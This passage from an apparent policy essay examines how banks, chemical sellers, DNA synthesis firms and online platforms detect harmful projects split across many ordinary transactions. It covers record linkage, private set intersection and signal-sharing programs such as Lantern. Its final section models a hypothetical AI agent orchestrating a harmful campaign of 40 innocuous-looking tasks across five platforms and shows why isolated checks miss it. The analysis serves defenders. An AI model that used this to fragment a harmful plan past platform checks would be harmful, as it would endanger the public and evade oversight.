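A case from Singapore shows how reports from several banks can complement each other. In 2019 a bank warned the police about a trading company that it suspected of inventing shipments and using shell companies. The police shared information with other banks, which then filed their own reports. The company's former chief financial officer had defrauded 16 financial institutions of more than $469 million, and in 2023 a court sentenced her to 20 years in prison. As with the DHL parcels, the records became much more useful once someone had a suspicion to investigate.

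Money laundering investigations usually start with information from outside the banks. More than 80% of Singapore's 11,189 money laundering investigations over five years began with complaints from victims of online fraud. Most financial institutions told FATF that they filed reports mainly in response to bad news coverage or contact from the authorities. A harmful project split into small jobs may have no victim to complain until the harm is done.

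### What task platforms lack

Banks must verify their customers, so a name that appears at two banks probably belongs to a real person whom both have checked. Most task platforms know much less about their requesters. Matching encrypted phone numbers or email addresses between platforms would miss a requester who gave each platform different contact details.

Most task platforms also don't have a duty, as banks do, to monitor payments and report suspicious ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which include many online platforms, to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. But it doesn't require them to search for such crimes.

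Payment records are also easier to compare than task descriptions. A payment has an amount, a time, a sender and a recipient, whereas two requesters can describe the same park in different words. Laundered money connects the accounts it passes through, but workers on a divided project don't normally pay one another, so their only financial link may be a common payer. Even that link disappears if the orchestrator pays from several unconnected accounts.

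Payment companies that serve task platforms could still help detect harmful projects, since many of them have the same duties as banks. They might notice that one payer is paying workers on three marketplaces, unless the payments were made in cryptocurrency outside their systems. They would need the marketplaces to tell them what the jobs were.

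## Purchases that are suspicious only in combination

Banks can usually see which shop a customer paid but not what the customer bought. Sellers know what they sold, and in two trades, *explosives precursors* and synthetic DNA, they also look for orders that could serve a harmful purpose. Explosives precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. Companies make synthetic DNA to order for laboratories.

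### What sellers of explosives precursors must report

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, has two lists of chemicals. Members of the public may buy chemicals on the first list above a set concentration only if their country issues licenses and they have one. Anyone may buy chemicals on the second list. Sellers must report a transaction involving chemicals on either list if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer wants to make explosives illegally.

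Article 9 tells sellers to consider all the circumstances, and in particular whether the customer:

- is unclear about what the chemical is for
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use
- won't prove their identity, their address or, where it matters, that they are buying for a business
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash

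Only the third ground concerns the goods themselves, while the others mostly concern the customer's behaviour, which is much easier to observe in a shop than online. The Regulation doesn't define an uncommon combination, so a seller needs to know what ordinary customers buy. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) are meant to help, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

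A seller may accept or refuse a suspicious order, but must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night, giving the reasons and, if possible, the customer's identity. The 24 hours start when the seller considers the order suspicious, not when the sale is made, so no deadline applies if the seller notices nothing.

Sellers must also check the identity of licensed and professional buyers of restricted chemicals and keep those details for 18 months. Police can ask for these details once they have a suspect. The duty doesn't cover ordinary customers who buy from the second list, so their purchases may leave only a normal sales record.

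### Why marketplaces have the better view

Online marketplaces have the same duty as sellers to detect and report suspicious transactions. They don't have to verify customers' identities, but they must inform sellers of the rules and help them comply, for instance with tools for checking licenses.

When a customer buys from three sellers on one marketplace, each seller sees one order, but the marketplace sees all three under one account. If the customer uses two marketplaces, neither has the full record, and the contact point can combine only what each reports.

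The Regulation does not impose a general duty to monitor customers, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures is not liable for suspicious transactions it misses. A check that examined only orders for listed products would fit these limits fairly well, since it would ignore nearly everything people buy.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees voted 85 to four in November to back stricter draft rules for chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs. Marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorization before publishing a listing. This would keep out unauthorized sellers but do little to reveal what one customer had bought from several authorized ones.

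### Few reports and uneven enforcement

Much of the public evidence on reporting comes from an earlier version of the rules, which applied from September 2014. According to a European Parliament summary, most member states complied by January 2017 and had seen an increase in reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances. The increase could mean that misuse had risen or that more sellers had heard of the rules. The European Commission thought it was too early to draw conclusions from the data. Lawmakers replaced the rules in 2019, writing that they had not adequately prevented criminals from getting precursors.

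Kruize and Gruter (2021) studied the Dutch version of the system in *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven* and interviewed 43 representatives of companies, agencies and other groups. The police desk for homemade explosives registered 407 suspicious transactions and six thefts or disappearances between 2017 and 2020. That is about two suspicious transactions a week in a country of more than 17 million people, few enough to investigate each one.

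By contrast, some sellers told the researchers that they made dozens of reports a year, and others claimed hundreds. Sellers sent their reports to a desk at the tax authority's investigation service, which also handled drug precursors and forwarded the relevant reports to the police. Kruize and Gruter suggest that most of the missing reports may have been about drugs. If not, either the sellers were exaggerating or some reports never reached the police desk.

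Dutch rules also required companies to keep overviews of their sales of restricted chemicals. These overviews could have shown how one customer's purchases added up over time. But Kruize and Gruter knew of no company that prepared one in advance, and the inspectorate asked for them only occasionally, when it already had a specific suspicion.

Sellers wanted to know what became of their reports, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021), a letter from the justice minister to the Dutch lower house. The minister agreed to look into feedback for sellers with the police, expecting it to lead to more and better reports. This seems right, since the simulated banks in Project Hertha also did best when they learned which warnings had been correct. The minister also promised to improve information sharing among the police, customs and the inspectorate.

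Dutch journalists have tested how easy it is to buy such chemicals. After a television program bought some around 2016, the government said in answers published by the Tweede Kamer that the products were legal to sell and that sellers had to report only suspicious purchases. A regional broadcaster reported again in September 2022 on how easily people could buy them, prompting more questions in the Tweede Kamer. These tests show that the products are available. To learn whether sellers notice suspicious buyers, a tester would also have to ask the contact point whether the seller reported the purchase, because sellers can report a sale after completing it.

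Part of the system's effect comes from limiting what consumers can buy, which doesn't require detecting anyone. According to the minister, some chemicals were no longer on sale to Dutch consumers. Few people seem to have needed them. The government had expected about 100 license applications a year but received 24 in total between 2016 and June 2021, and granted half of them.

Enforcement across Europe is uneven. *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), a European Commission web page listing national measures, was last updated in November 2025, more than four years after the current rules took effect. It lists four countries as still preparing new legislation and seven others for which no further information had arrived. Some countries also have more than one place to report. Germany has 16 contact points, one for each state.

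Since February 2022, member states have had to send the European Commission yearly counts of reports, separating online from offline activity. These counts could show whether marketplaces report less than shops, but not how many suspicious orders both miss. The Commission planned to propose revising the rules in 2026, according to its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025). Its review was still under way in February 2026.

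### How DNA companies screen orders

A laboratory orders synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence it wants. Many companies use software to compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins, and an expert reviews any order that matches. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones, and researchers need some of the listed material to develop vaccines and tests.

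Each company compares only its own orders with the database, so if a customer divides a project among several companies, each has only part of it to judge. Buying from several companies isn't suspicious in itself, since laboratories do it to save money or time. The companies compete with one another, operate in different countries and keep orders confidential, because a sequence may reveal an unpublished discovery or a future product.

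Customer screening addresses part of this problem. A company checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible reason for the order. Every company can make these checks, and they are just as useful when an order contains only part of a project. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen customers as well as sequences. Customer screening is weaker against an insider employed at a legitimate laboratory.

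As at banks, screening also produces a verified name, which companies would need to recognize that two of them were serving the same person.

### Screening without revealing the order

Two organizations have built free tools that protect customers' secrets. SecureDNA, a system that grew out of academic research, works roughly like this:

1. The DNA company's computer divides the order into short pieces and disguises them with cryptography.
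2. SecureDNA's servers process the disguised pieces with a secret key, without being able to read them.
3. The system compares the results with a list of hazards that it has disguised in the same way.
4. The company learns whether there was a match. It never sees the full list, and SecureDNA never sees the order.

The Swiss-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers screening software called the Common Mechanism. Companies run it on their own computers, so they don't have to send order data to an outside service. Both tools make it cheaper for a small company to screen its orders, but the tools mainly compare an order with a list of hazards, not with what the same customer has bought elsewhere.

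The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended something closer to a shared check. Government and industry would develop a way for DNA companies to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Like COSMIC, the Singaporean banks' platform, this would mostly help after one company had doubts about a customer.

In a more ambitious system, companies would send coded records of orders to a neutral body, which would alert them when one customer's combined orders resembled something on the list. That would be closer to what the Dutch banks attempted with TMNL and would raise the same privacy objection, though probably less strongly, because far fewer people order DNA than use a bank. Researchers would still have to trust the coding to protect unpublished work, and the companies would have to agree on how to identify a customer.

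### The law on DNA screening

At the start of 2026, no general law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU required every DNA company to screen its orders.

| Place | Position at the start of 2026 | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. | Nobody under a general law; the framework worked through conditions on research funding |
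| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 recommends screening both orders and customers. | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | The Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that included screening duties. | Nobody until the Parliament and member states agreed on a final law |

The American approach relies on the government's power as a funder, so it can influence companies that want to sell to universities but has less effect on those whose customers are all privately funded. Voluntary guidance has a similar weakness, because companies that skip screening can offer faster and cheaper service than those that pay for it. A legal duty to screen would remove that advantage within one country, though customers could still order from abroad.

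The European Commission's counterterrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (February 2026), promised a separate plan that year on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The plan was to explore ways to address the misuse of DNA synthesis and of biotechnology that uses AI. The agenda describes such risks as unlikely but potentially severe. The potential severity is a good reason to screen, but because the risks are unlikely, nearly all matches will be false positives.

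### Why these checks are possible at all

These purchases are easier to judge in combination when there is a limited list of things to watch, a limited number of sellers and an obvious place to report. Neither trade fully meets all three conditions, and ordinary errands meet almost none of them.

| Condition | Explosives precursors | Synthetic DNA | Photographs, van rental and deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
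| A list of things to watch | Two short lists of chemicals | Sequences from a limited set of dangerous microbes and toxins | None |
| Few sellers | No, but large chains and marketplaces can apply one policy to many sales | Yes, a small specialized industry | No, anyone with a phone or a van can offer them |
| One place to report | National contact points, though Germany has 16 | The FBI in the United States, with no single desk worldwide | The police, with no specialized desk |

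The list is the most important of the three. It lets a seller ignore the vast majority of orders. Experts know what people can make from the items on it, so they can say which are dangerous together. Lawmakers can also update it. For example, the Commission can add chemicals to the EU's second list, urgently if necessary, because criminals may change what they use.

Nobody could write a list of suspicious errands comparable to a list of suspicious chemicals. A chemical's properties limit what someone can make with it, but a photograph or a van could be part of nearly any project. A rule against photographing entrances would catch estate agents, insurers and wedding planners. People moving house use vans, and a delivery can contain almost anything.

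Errands also have many more sellers. A requester can rent a van from a national company, find a photographer on a marketplace and ask a neighbor's son to collect a box. Even if all three became suspicious, they would have no shared place to report it, like the precursor contact points, where an official could recognize that the reports were about the same project.

### Rare combinations are seldom harmful

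Retailers can find out which products belong together without anyone writing a list. The usual method is to count how often two products appear in the same order and compare this with the number expected by chance. One common measure is called *lift*:

lift = share of orders with both products ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)

Suppose a shop has a million orders, of which 2,000 include a tent and 1,000 include a camping stove. If people chose the two independently, about two orders would include both. If 300 do, that is 150 times the expected number, a ratio called the lift, and the shop has good reason to show stoves to people who buy tents. In 2003 Amazon engineers described a related system that calculates in advance which products are similar, so the website can make suggestions immediately.

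A labor marketplace could calculate the same thing for tasks that share an account or address. It might find that cleaning, minor repairs and photographs often go together because people order them when selling a home. Staff doing link checks could then give less attention to groups of tasks that match a familiar harmless project.

There are far too many rare combinations to reverse the method and flag those that hardly ever occur. A shop with 100,000 products has about five billion possible pairs. If each of its million orders includes five products, each order contains ten pairs, so the orders contain at most ten million different pairs in total. At least 99.8% of possible pairs never occur in those orders, so someone who buys a birdbath and a trombone mute may well be the first customer to do so.

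What matters is how much more often a combination occurs in harmful projects than in harmless ones:

odds of harm after seeing the combination = odds before × (its frequency in harmful projects ÷ its frequency in harmless projects)

Counting ordinary orders gives only the denominator of that fraction. Experts can estimate the numerator for precursors and DNA from what the items can make. To estimate it for errands, a platform would need many examples of harmful projects, and few exist, at least for terrorism. *ProtectEU* reports 58 terrorist incidents in the EU in 2024. The people responsible didn't all use the same methods, and not all of them hired anyone.

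Even strong evidence may not be enough to show that a project is harmful. Suppose one project in a million is harmful, and a certain combination of tasks is 1,000 times as common in harmful projects as in harmless ones. Only about one in 1,000 projects with that combination would be harmful. An unusual combination can also be harmless. A grandmother's birthday party might be the only project a marketplace ever sees with forty chairs, a lookout and a hidden trumpeter.

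### Listing places instead of goods

A marketplace could get some of the benefits of a short list by listing places, such as power stations, railway control buildings and army recruitment offices. A single photograph or delivery at one of these places would not trigger an alert. But if different accounts ordered photographs of the entrance, rented storage nearby and booked a delivery for a particular time within two weeks, staff could ask what the tasks were for.

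Checking only for addresses on a list would produce far fewer alerts than searching a city for every unusual combination. It might also have some chance of detecting a plot like the one in Kamianets-Podilskyi, if the handler had hired people through a marketplace instead of Telegram. The list would be sensitive because it would show which places the authorities worried about. A government could keep it secret with a system like SecureDNA's, in which platforms would learn only whether an address matches.

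Many real targets would not be on the list. Russian-directed recruits burned an IKEA store in Vilnius and individual soldiers' vehicles, and two of the DHL parcels were addressed to ordinary places in London and Birmingham. Adding every large shop and private address would cover such targets but bring back most of the false positives the list was supposed to avoid.

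## Sharing account signals between online platforms

A list of sensitive places is less useful when a requester spreads tasks over several marketplaces, because each company may see only one task near a given address. The companies could still connect the tasks if they recognized that the same requester posted them. They would need a reliable way to link accounts and a safe way to compare their accounts with another company's.

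### Exact and weaker matches

The simplest way to link two accounts is to find a phone number, email address, payment card or device that they share. Software first puts the details into a standard form, so that a phone number with a country code matches the same number without one. A site can recognize a device by a cookie, a small file the site stored on it earlier, or by a *device fingerprint*, a combination of settings such as browser version, screen size and language. Fingerprints are less certain, because two phones of the same model may have identical settings. Even an exact match can link two different people, for instance when a phone company reassigns an old number.

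Other details only make a link more likely. An IP address identifies an internet connection rather than a person. Posting times can help on a site with few posts, such as RentAHuman in its first weeks. Spelling and punctuation habits can identify the writer of a long text, but most task posts are only a few lines. Wording is probably becoming weaker evidence, because strangers who ask the same AI model to write a post may get similar text.

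### Three accounts and an internet café

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter described what is still the standard way to combine such evidence. For each detail, an analyst estimates how much more often it matches when two accounts have one controller than when they have two:

factor for a match = share of same-controller pairs that match ÷ share of different-controller pairs that match

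A mismatch has its own factor, calculated the same way from the pairs that differ. The analyst then multiplies:

odds of one controller = odds before ×  factor for each detail

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 requester accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to people with exactly two accounts each. That makes 5,000 true pairs among about five billion possible ones, so if two accounts are picked at random, the odds that the same person controls both are about one to a million. The rates in this table are invented.

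| Detail | Matches, one controller | Matches, two controllers | Factor if it matches | Factor if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 30% | 1 in 10 million | 3,000,000 | 0.7 |
| Network address | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.4 |
| Nearly identical wording | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Posted within ten minutes | 10% | 1 in 500 | 50 | 0.9 |

Accounts A and B use the same card and nearly identical wording, but different network addresses and posting times. The odds that the same party controls both are 216 to 1. Accounts A and C use different cards but match on everything else, so the odds for that pair are 42 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

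The link between A and C is false. Their owners are strangers who posted from the same internet café and copied the same popular template for a moving job. The factor of 6,000 is an average over all network addresses, but 300 of the marketplace's accounts have used this café. An unrelated account has a 0.3% chance of being one of them, so the factor should be 200. The café's customers also tend to post during its opening hours. If one in 50 unrelated pairs there posts within ten minutes, the factor for timing falls from 50 to 5. With both corrections, the probability that A and C have one controller drops to about one in eight.

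Multiplying the factors assumes that each detail matches for a separate reason. A married couple may share a card, a home network and a tablet, and the formula would count these as three independent pieces of evidence even though all three come from living together.

Grouping linked accounts can also create more false links. Software that links A with B and A with C will often group all three, although B and C match only on wording and have about a one in 20,000 chance of sharing a controller. The marketplace could add a new account to a group only if it matches most of the accounts already there, but would then miss some true links.

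An incorrect link between accounts can still help detect a divided project. In the birthday party example, one card paid for three jobs. Software might wrongly conclude that one person controlled all the accounts involved, but the jobs did belong to the same project.

### Comparing customers without exchanging lists

Two marketplaces could find their shared requesters by swapping customer lists, but each would reveal all its customers to a competitor. Companies often exchange hashes instead. A *hash function* turns a phone number into a fixed-length code. The same number always produces the same code, and nobody can calculate the number directly from the code.

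Hashing protects phone numbers poorly because there are so few possible numbers. A company that receives the hashes can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches, which takes a good graphics card seconds. Adding a secret word to each number before hashing keeps outsiders from doing this, but both companies must know the word for their hashes to match, so each can still recover the other's numbers.

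*Private set intersection* solves this problem. It lets company A learn which of its phone numbers company B also has, without either of them seeing the rest of the other's list. One version works like this:

1. The companies agree on a public method for turning each phone number into a large whole number, and on a large prime number *p*. After each calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by *p*.
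2. Company A chooses a secret number *a*, raises each of its converted phone numbers to the power *a* and sends the results to company B.
3. Company B raises these results to its own secret power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own converted phone numbers to the power *b* and sends them to A.
4. Company A raises B's values to the power *a*. Both lists have now gone through both secret powers.
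5. Company A compares the two lists. The order of the powers makes no difference, so a phone number that both companies have gives the same result on each list.

For example, let *p* be 23, *a* be 3 and *b* be 5, and let a phone number convert to 4. Company A calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and B calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3. In the other direction, B calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and A calculates 12³, which also leaves 3. If *p* is instead a suitable prime hundreds of digits long, neither company can work out the other's secret.

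Company A can't test guesses about B's customers on its own, because it doesn't know *b*, but it could add guesses to the list it sends in step 2. If it included every possible phone number, it would learn all of B's numbers. The companies therefore need to limit the length of the lists or have a neutral body check them.

The method also finds only exact matches, and most of these would be ordinary people who use two marketplaces. The companies could shorten the list by comparing only requesters who had posted in-person tasks in the same district in the same week. Staff would still have to work out whether the tasks were connected.

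### Lantern: signals about child abuse

Some large platforms already share account details through Lantern, a program the Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs to combat online child sexual abuse. It began in 2023 with eight companies, including Discord, Google, Meta and Roblox, according to the group's *Announcing Lantern*. It had 31 members at the end of 2025, and the group's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* now puts the number at 35.

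Members exchange *signals*, information that may help another company find abuse on its service. A signal may be a web address, a hash of an illegal image, a code word or information about an account. Account information can include a name, date of birth or contact details, according to BSR, a consultancy the Tech Coalition hired to assess Lantern's effects on human rights.

Before uploading a signal, a Lantern member must review the case manually and add at least one label from a shared list. A member that receives the signal looks for and investigates related activity on its own platform. It may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically.

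The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals shared that year, including 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, and 32,729 keywords and AI prompts. Only 6,941 signals, or 0.7%, contained account information, the kind most useful for linking requesters.

The next table compares the enforcement that members attributed to Lantern with the figures in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. It leaves out action by the company that first shared the signal.

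| Action by other members | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by 69% in a year when Lantern gained members. The Tech Coalition says changes between years are partly due to how companies handle signals and record results. It treats the totals as minimums because reporting is voluntary and only 26 companies contributed figures. But it acknowledges that members shared less account information than before and that some signals concern old activity that companies have already dealt with.

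These figures don't show Lantern's precision, because the Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many signals members investigated without finding anything. The nearest evidence comes from a pilot with payment companies. Before the pilot ended in 2025, technology companies shared 1,935 signals, which helped start 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. Some of those investigations were still open when the pilot ended.

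In one case, police asked Meta for information for a child abuse investigation. Meta found signs of a wider network and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, the payments would have been difficult to recognize as abuse without the context from Meta.

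In another case, Meta shared web addresses and Discord usernames connected to a 17-year-old suspect in Brazil. Roblox used them to find alternate accounts linked to a user it had already banned. Linking accounts across companies worked here because Meta had started with strong evidence about one person.

Lantern may be too slow to catch a project that takes one afternoon. In 2025, 22 members used it through a web page and only five connected their own software to it. Platforms can spend days investigating a long-running abuser, but a requester who needs five errands may finish before anyone reads the signal.

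### Sharing data on scams and terrorist content

The Global Signal Exchange collects signals about scams and other online fraud, including web addresses, network addresses and emails. The British nonprofit Oxford Information Labs owns the exchange, which launched in January 2025, according to Cifas, the UK's fraud prevention service. Google is a co-founder, and the exchange has collected 1.2 billion signals, SecurityBrief reports. That is roughly 1,200 times as many as Lantern members shared in 2025, but the totals are a poor measure of which program is more useful, since a scammer can create thousands of web addresses and abandon them within hours.

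In September 2026 the Global Signal Exchange announced a partnership with XConnect, which supplies information about phone numbers. The partners plan to combine this information with the exchange's internet data to find scams that use several services, according to Somos' *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams* (2026). This could help link requesters, because a labor marketplace often has little more than a phone number and an email address for them. The announcement includes no results.

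The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database where members can share hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents they find. The database contains no information about users. If someone uploads the same material to another member's platform, that member can find the match and decide what to do. Some of these hashes match only identical files, but GIFCT also accepts *perceptual hashes*, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses a picture.

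At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 different items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Nearly all the items were images and videos, and only about 200 were texts. A match shows that two people posted the same material. This may be useful for removing a propaganda video, but it is weak evidence that the two people know each other, because thousands of strangers share such videos.

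### Few members from labor, delivery or payments

| Program | Payment companies | Labor or delivery companies | Can members share task posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Block, PayPal and Western Union | None among the members the Tech Coalition names in its text | Only if connected to child sexual abuse |
| Global Signal Exchange | Some financial institutions; talks with major banks and payment brands in 2026 | None named in its announcements | Addresses and contact details from scams, but no category for tasks |
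| GIFCT database | None among the named users | None among the named users, though LinkedIn carries job ads | No, only terrorist or violent extremist material |

The Tech Coalition opened Lantern to financial institutions worldwide in May 2026. Payment companies can receive signals from Lantern but can't contribute their own. This limits Lantern's use for tracing money, because a payment company that noticed one payer behind several suspicious accounts couldn't warn the other members through it. The signals that payment companies receive are still useful. Block (2026) points out that financial institutions often can't see the messages behind a transaction, and technology companies can supply that context.

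It is less clear whether financial institutions participate in the Global Signal Exchange. Sims, in Security Matters magazine, lists them among its participants, while New Business quotes the exchange as being "in positive discussions" with major banks and global payment brands. Both can be true if some smaller institutions have joined. Banks also have an indirect route to the exchange through Cifas, whose nearly 800 members include banks, retailers, insurers and telecom companies.

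GIFCT's 39 members include four e-commerce companies, a travel marketplace and one company in "monetization and finance," but GIFCT has no category for labor or delivery. GIFCT does not name Telegram, where Russian handlers recruit saboteurs, among the companies using the database or preparing to. Even if Telegram did use it, the database consists almost entirely of pictures and videos, so a text ad for "simple technical work" would fit poorly.

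None of the three programs was built for task posts. A labor marketplace could join and check its requesters for known abusers or scammers, but it would not find an orchestrator with no such record. No marketplace would have a reason to send the first signal about a well-divided project, because no task in the project breaks a rule by itself. The banks' COSMIC platform in Singapore has much the same limit.

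A similar program for marketplaces would be most useful once someone has recognized one task as harmful. The marketplace could then share the requester's phone number, payment card and callback address so that other companies could search for related jobs, much as carriers could search for related shipments after a parcel fire.

AI developers might be especially useful members, because a conversation in which an AI system plans a project may contain the whole plan. Anthropic has already joined GIFCT, and OpenAI has joined Lantern. Lantern accepts AI prompts as signals, but only those related to child abuse.

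### Mistakes that follow people between sites

When one company wrongly closes someone's account, that person can usually go to a competitor, but a shared signal may lead the competitor to close their account too. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* warns that signals lose context when they move between platforms. For example, one company may flag conversations that contain a certain word, and another may receive the word without the conversations that made it suspicious. BSR considers such mistakes more likely for behavior that is hard to define, such as grooming, than for known illegal images. Suspicious combinations of errands would be even harder to define than grooming.

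Lantern's main safeguard is requiring every member to investigate signals for itself. This helps, but small chances of error add up across companies. If ten companies receive a false signal and each has a 5% chance of wrongly acting on it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. BSR also doubts that every member will review signals equally carefully, because some have fewer moderators.

Someone who loses accounts at several companies must appeal to each one separately. BSR warns that members may also fail to explain that another company's signal contributed to the decision, or may be slow to correct a mistake. On labor marketplaces, this could cost a worker most of their income or leave a small business unable to hire, without either knowing the original accusation.

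When it announced Lantern, the Tech Coalition had carried out nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It limits how long signals stay in the database, and members removed 44,210 of them in 2025. After a signal is removed, the Tech Coalition keeps only its type and removal date. This protects people's privacy, but it also prevents the Tech Coalition from using its own records to identify people who lost an account because of a signal that turned out to be wrong.

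BSR also recommended exploring outside audits and access for researchers, and the Tech Coalition agreed to do so. BSR has since reviewed the use of AI-related signals and the expansion to payment companies. These reviews examined risks and procedures. An audit that sampled individual signals and checked how many were correct would be more informative because it would provide the missing estimate of precision.

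Lantern has stricter rules for sharing information about children who appear to have abused other children. Members must take extra care to confirm that sharing is necessary, and may send the information only to the company directly concerned. Marketplaces could treat doubtful links the same way. A company with a weak suspicion could ask one competitor about one account instead of sending an accusation to everyone.

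Critics also worry that a program aimed at one serious crime will gradually take on others. GIFCT's database, for example, originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. It then expanded, each time for a sensible reason, to attackers' recordings of their own violence in 2019, and later to manifestos and to web addresses where such material appears.

BSR fears that political pressure could push Lantern in the same direction, for instance toward treating information about transgender health as a danger to children. A fixed list of labels makes such changes easier to notice. But a project split into small jobs would need a vague label such as "suspicious tasks," which could easily cover protest organizers, who also photograph places, move equipment and coordinate arrivals. Governments might also ask for the data, and they would want a database of possible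 saboteurs even more than one of scammers.

Competition law is another obstacle because marketplaces that share signals are also rivals. If they agreed to ban everyone on a shared list, a rejected requester could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Lantern's rule that each company makes its own decision should reduce this risk as well as protecting users. Companies could also misuse a safety program to learn about each other's customers and sales. Private set intersection would hide most of the companies' customers from one another, and a neutral administrator could keep prices and order volumes out of the exchange.

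## Testing the checks on a hypothetical AI-run campaign

Companies that share signals still have to find the campaign's tasks among all the ordinary ones. How hard this is depends on numbers that platforms don't publish, so the example below uses invented numbers.

### Forty tasks on five platforms

Suppose an AI agent is the orchestrator of a harmful project and divides it into 40 tasks, such as photographs, deliveries, phone calls and van rentals. Each task looks ordinary, pays properly and breaks no rule. The other assumptions are:

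| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the campaign | 20 days, with two new tasks a day |
| Platforms | Five, with eight of the campaign's tasks on each |
| All tasks | One million a day on the five platforms together, or 200,000 on each |
| Harmful tasks | Ten a day, two from this campaign and eight from others |

Upwork's users published about two million job posts in 2025, or roughly 5,500 a day, so the assumed total of a million tasks a day makes sense only if the platforms also handle deliveries and other quick orders.

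A link check compares tasks two at a time. A group of *n* tasks contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the campaign's 40 tasks make 780 pairs. Each of the five platforms has eight of those tasks, which make 28 pairs. If the platforms don't exchange data, they can therefore compare only 140 of the 780 pairs, or 18%.

| Platforms that pool their data | Pairs that someone can compare | Share of all pairs |
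|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 18% |
| Two | 204 | 26% |
| Three | 332 | 43% |
| Four | 524 | 67% |
| All five | 780 | 100% |

Each new member adds more pairs than the one before. This is awkward because the first two platforms would have to set up the exchange and would gain only 64 pairs.

Spreading tasks out over time also reduces the number of pairs a platform can check. If the eight tasks on a platform come two and a half days apart and the platform compares each task only with those from the previous week, it can check 13 of its 28 pairs. The five platforms together would then check 8% of the campaign's pairs.

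The 18% figure overstates the loss in one way, since staff don't need to link every pair. Seven correct links are enough to join eight tasks into one group, and eight related tasks may justify asking the requester a question. But platforms working alone can't discover that their five groups belong together, because staff at one might see eight phone calls without knowing that anyone had rented a van.

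### False alarms from checking single tasks

On RentAHuman, the seven screening rules in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* wrongly flagged one of about 252 harmless posts, or 0.4%. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce:

false alarms = 999,990 ÷ 252 ≈ 4,000 a day

precision = 10 ÷ (10 + 4,000) ≈ 0.25%

This calculation assumes perfect recall, which is far too optimistic. The rules flag signs of crude abuse, such as requests for bulk accounts, and would probably miss all 40 tasks. Even with perfect recall, staff who spent ten minutes on each file would need more than 80 eight-hour shifts a day to find ten harmful tasks.

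The error rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only one error in 252. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.01% to 2.2%, or 100 to 22,000 false alarms a day. Even at the low end, precision would be only 9%.

If harmful tasks were equally rare on a smaller platform, the checks would have the same precision but produce far fewer false alarms. With 5,500 tasks a day, the platform would get about 22 false alarms a day, which one person could review in an afternoon.

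### False links between pairs

One day's million tasks make about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a billion would produce about 500 false links a day. To find a 20-day campaign, the platforms would also have to compare tasks from different days. The 20 million tasks from those days make about 200 trillion pairs, so the same test would produce about 200,000 false links, compared with at most 780 true links from the campaign.

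Looking for groups would remove nearly all of these false links if the mistakes were independent. The expected number of groups of three unrelated tasks in which every pair is falsely linked is:

(20 million)³ ÷ 6 × (1 in a billion)³ ≈ 0.000001

Staff could then safely ignore any link outside such a group. But real mistakes are seldom independent. The 300 accounts in the internet café example would produce nearly 45,000 false pairs, all in one group that would look real.

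Even a perfect link test would leave the harder problem of deciding which projects are harmful. Suppose each payment card pays for two tasks during the 20 days. Matching cards would cut the 200 trillion pairs to ten million correct links, but nearly all of these would come from ordinary customers who had hired someone twice.

### Starting from one known task

The search becomes much easier once somebody has identified a harmful task, perhaps because the police have arrested a worker. Staff can then compare that one task with the other 20 million.

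Suppose they use a test that finds every true link but wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, a thousand times the false-link rate of the test above. It would find the campaign's other 39 tasks and about 20 unrelated ones, a precision of 66%. A platform searching only its own records would find seven related tasks and about four unrelated ones. Staff could easily check either list by hand.

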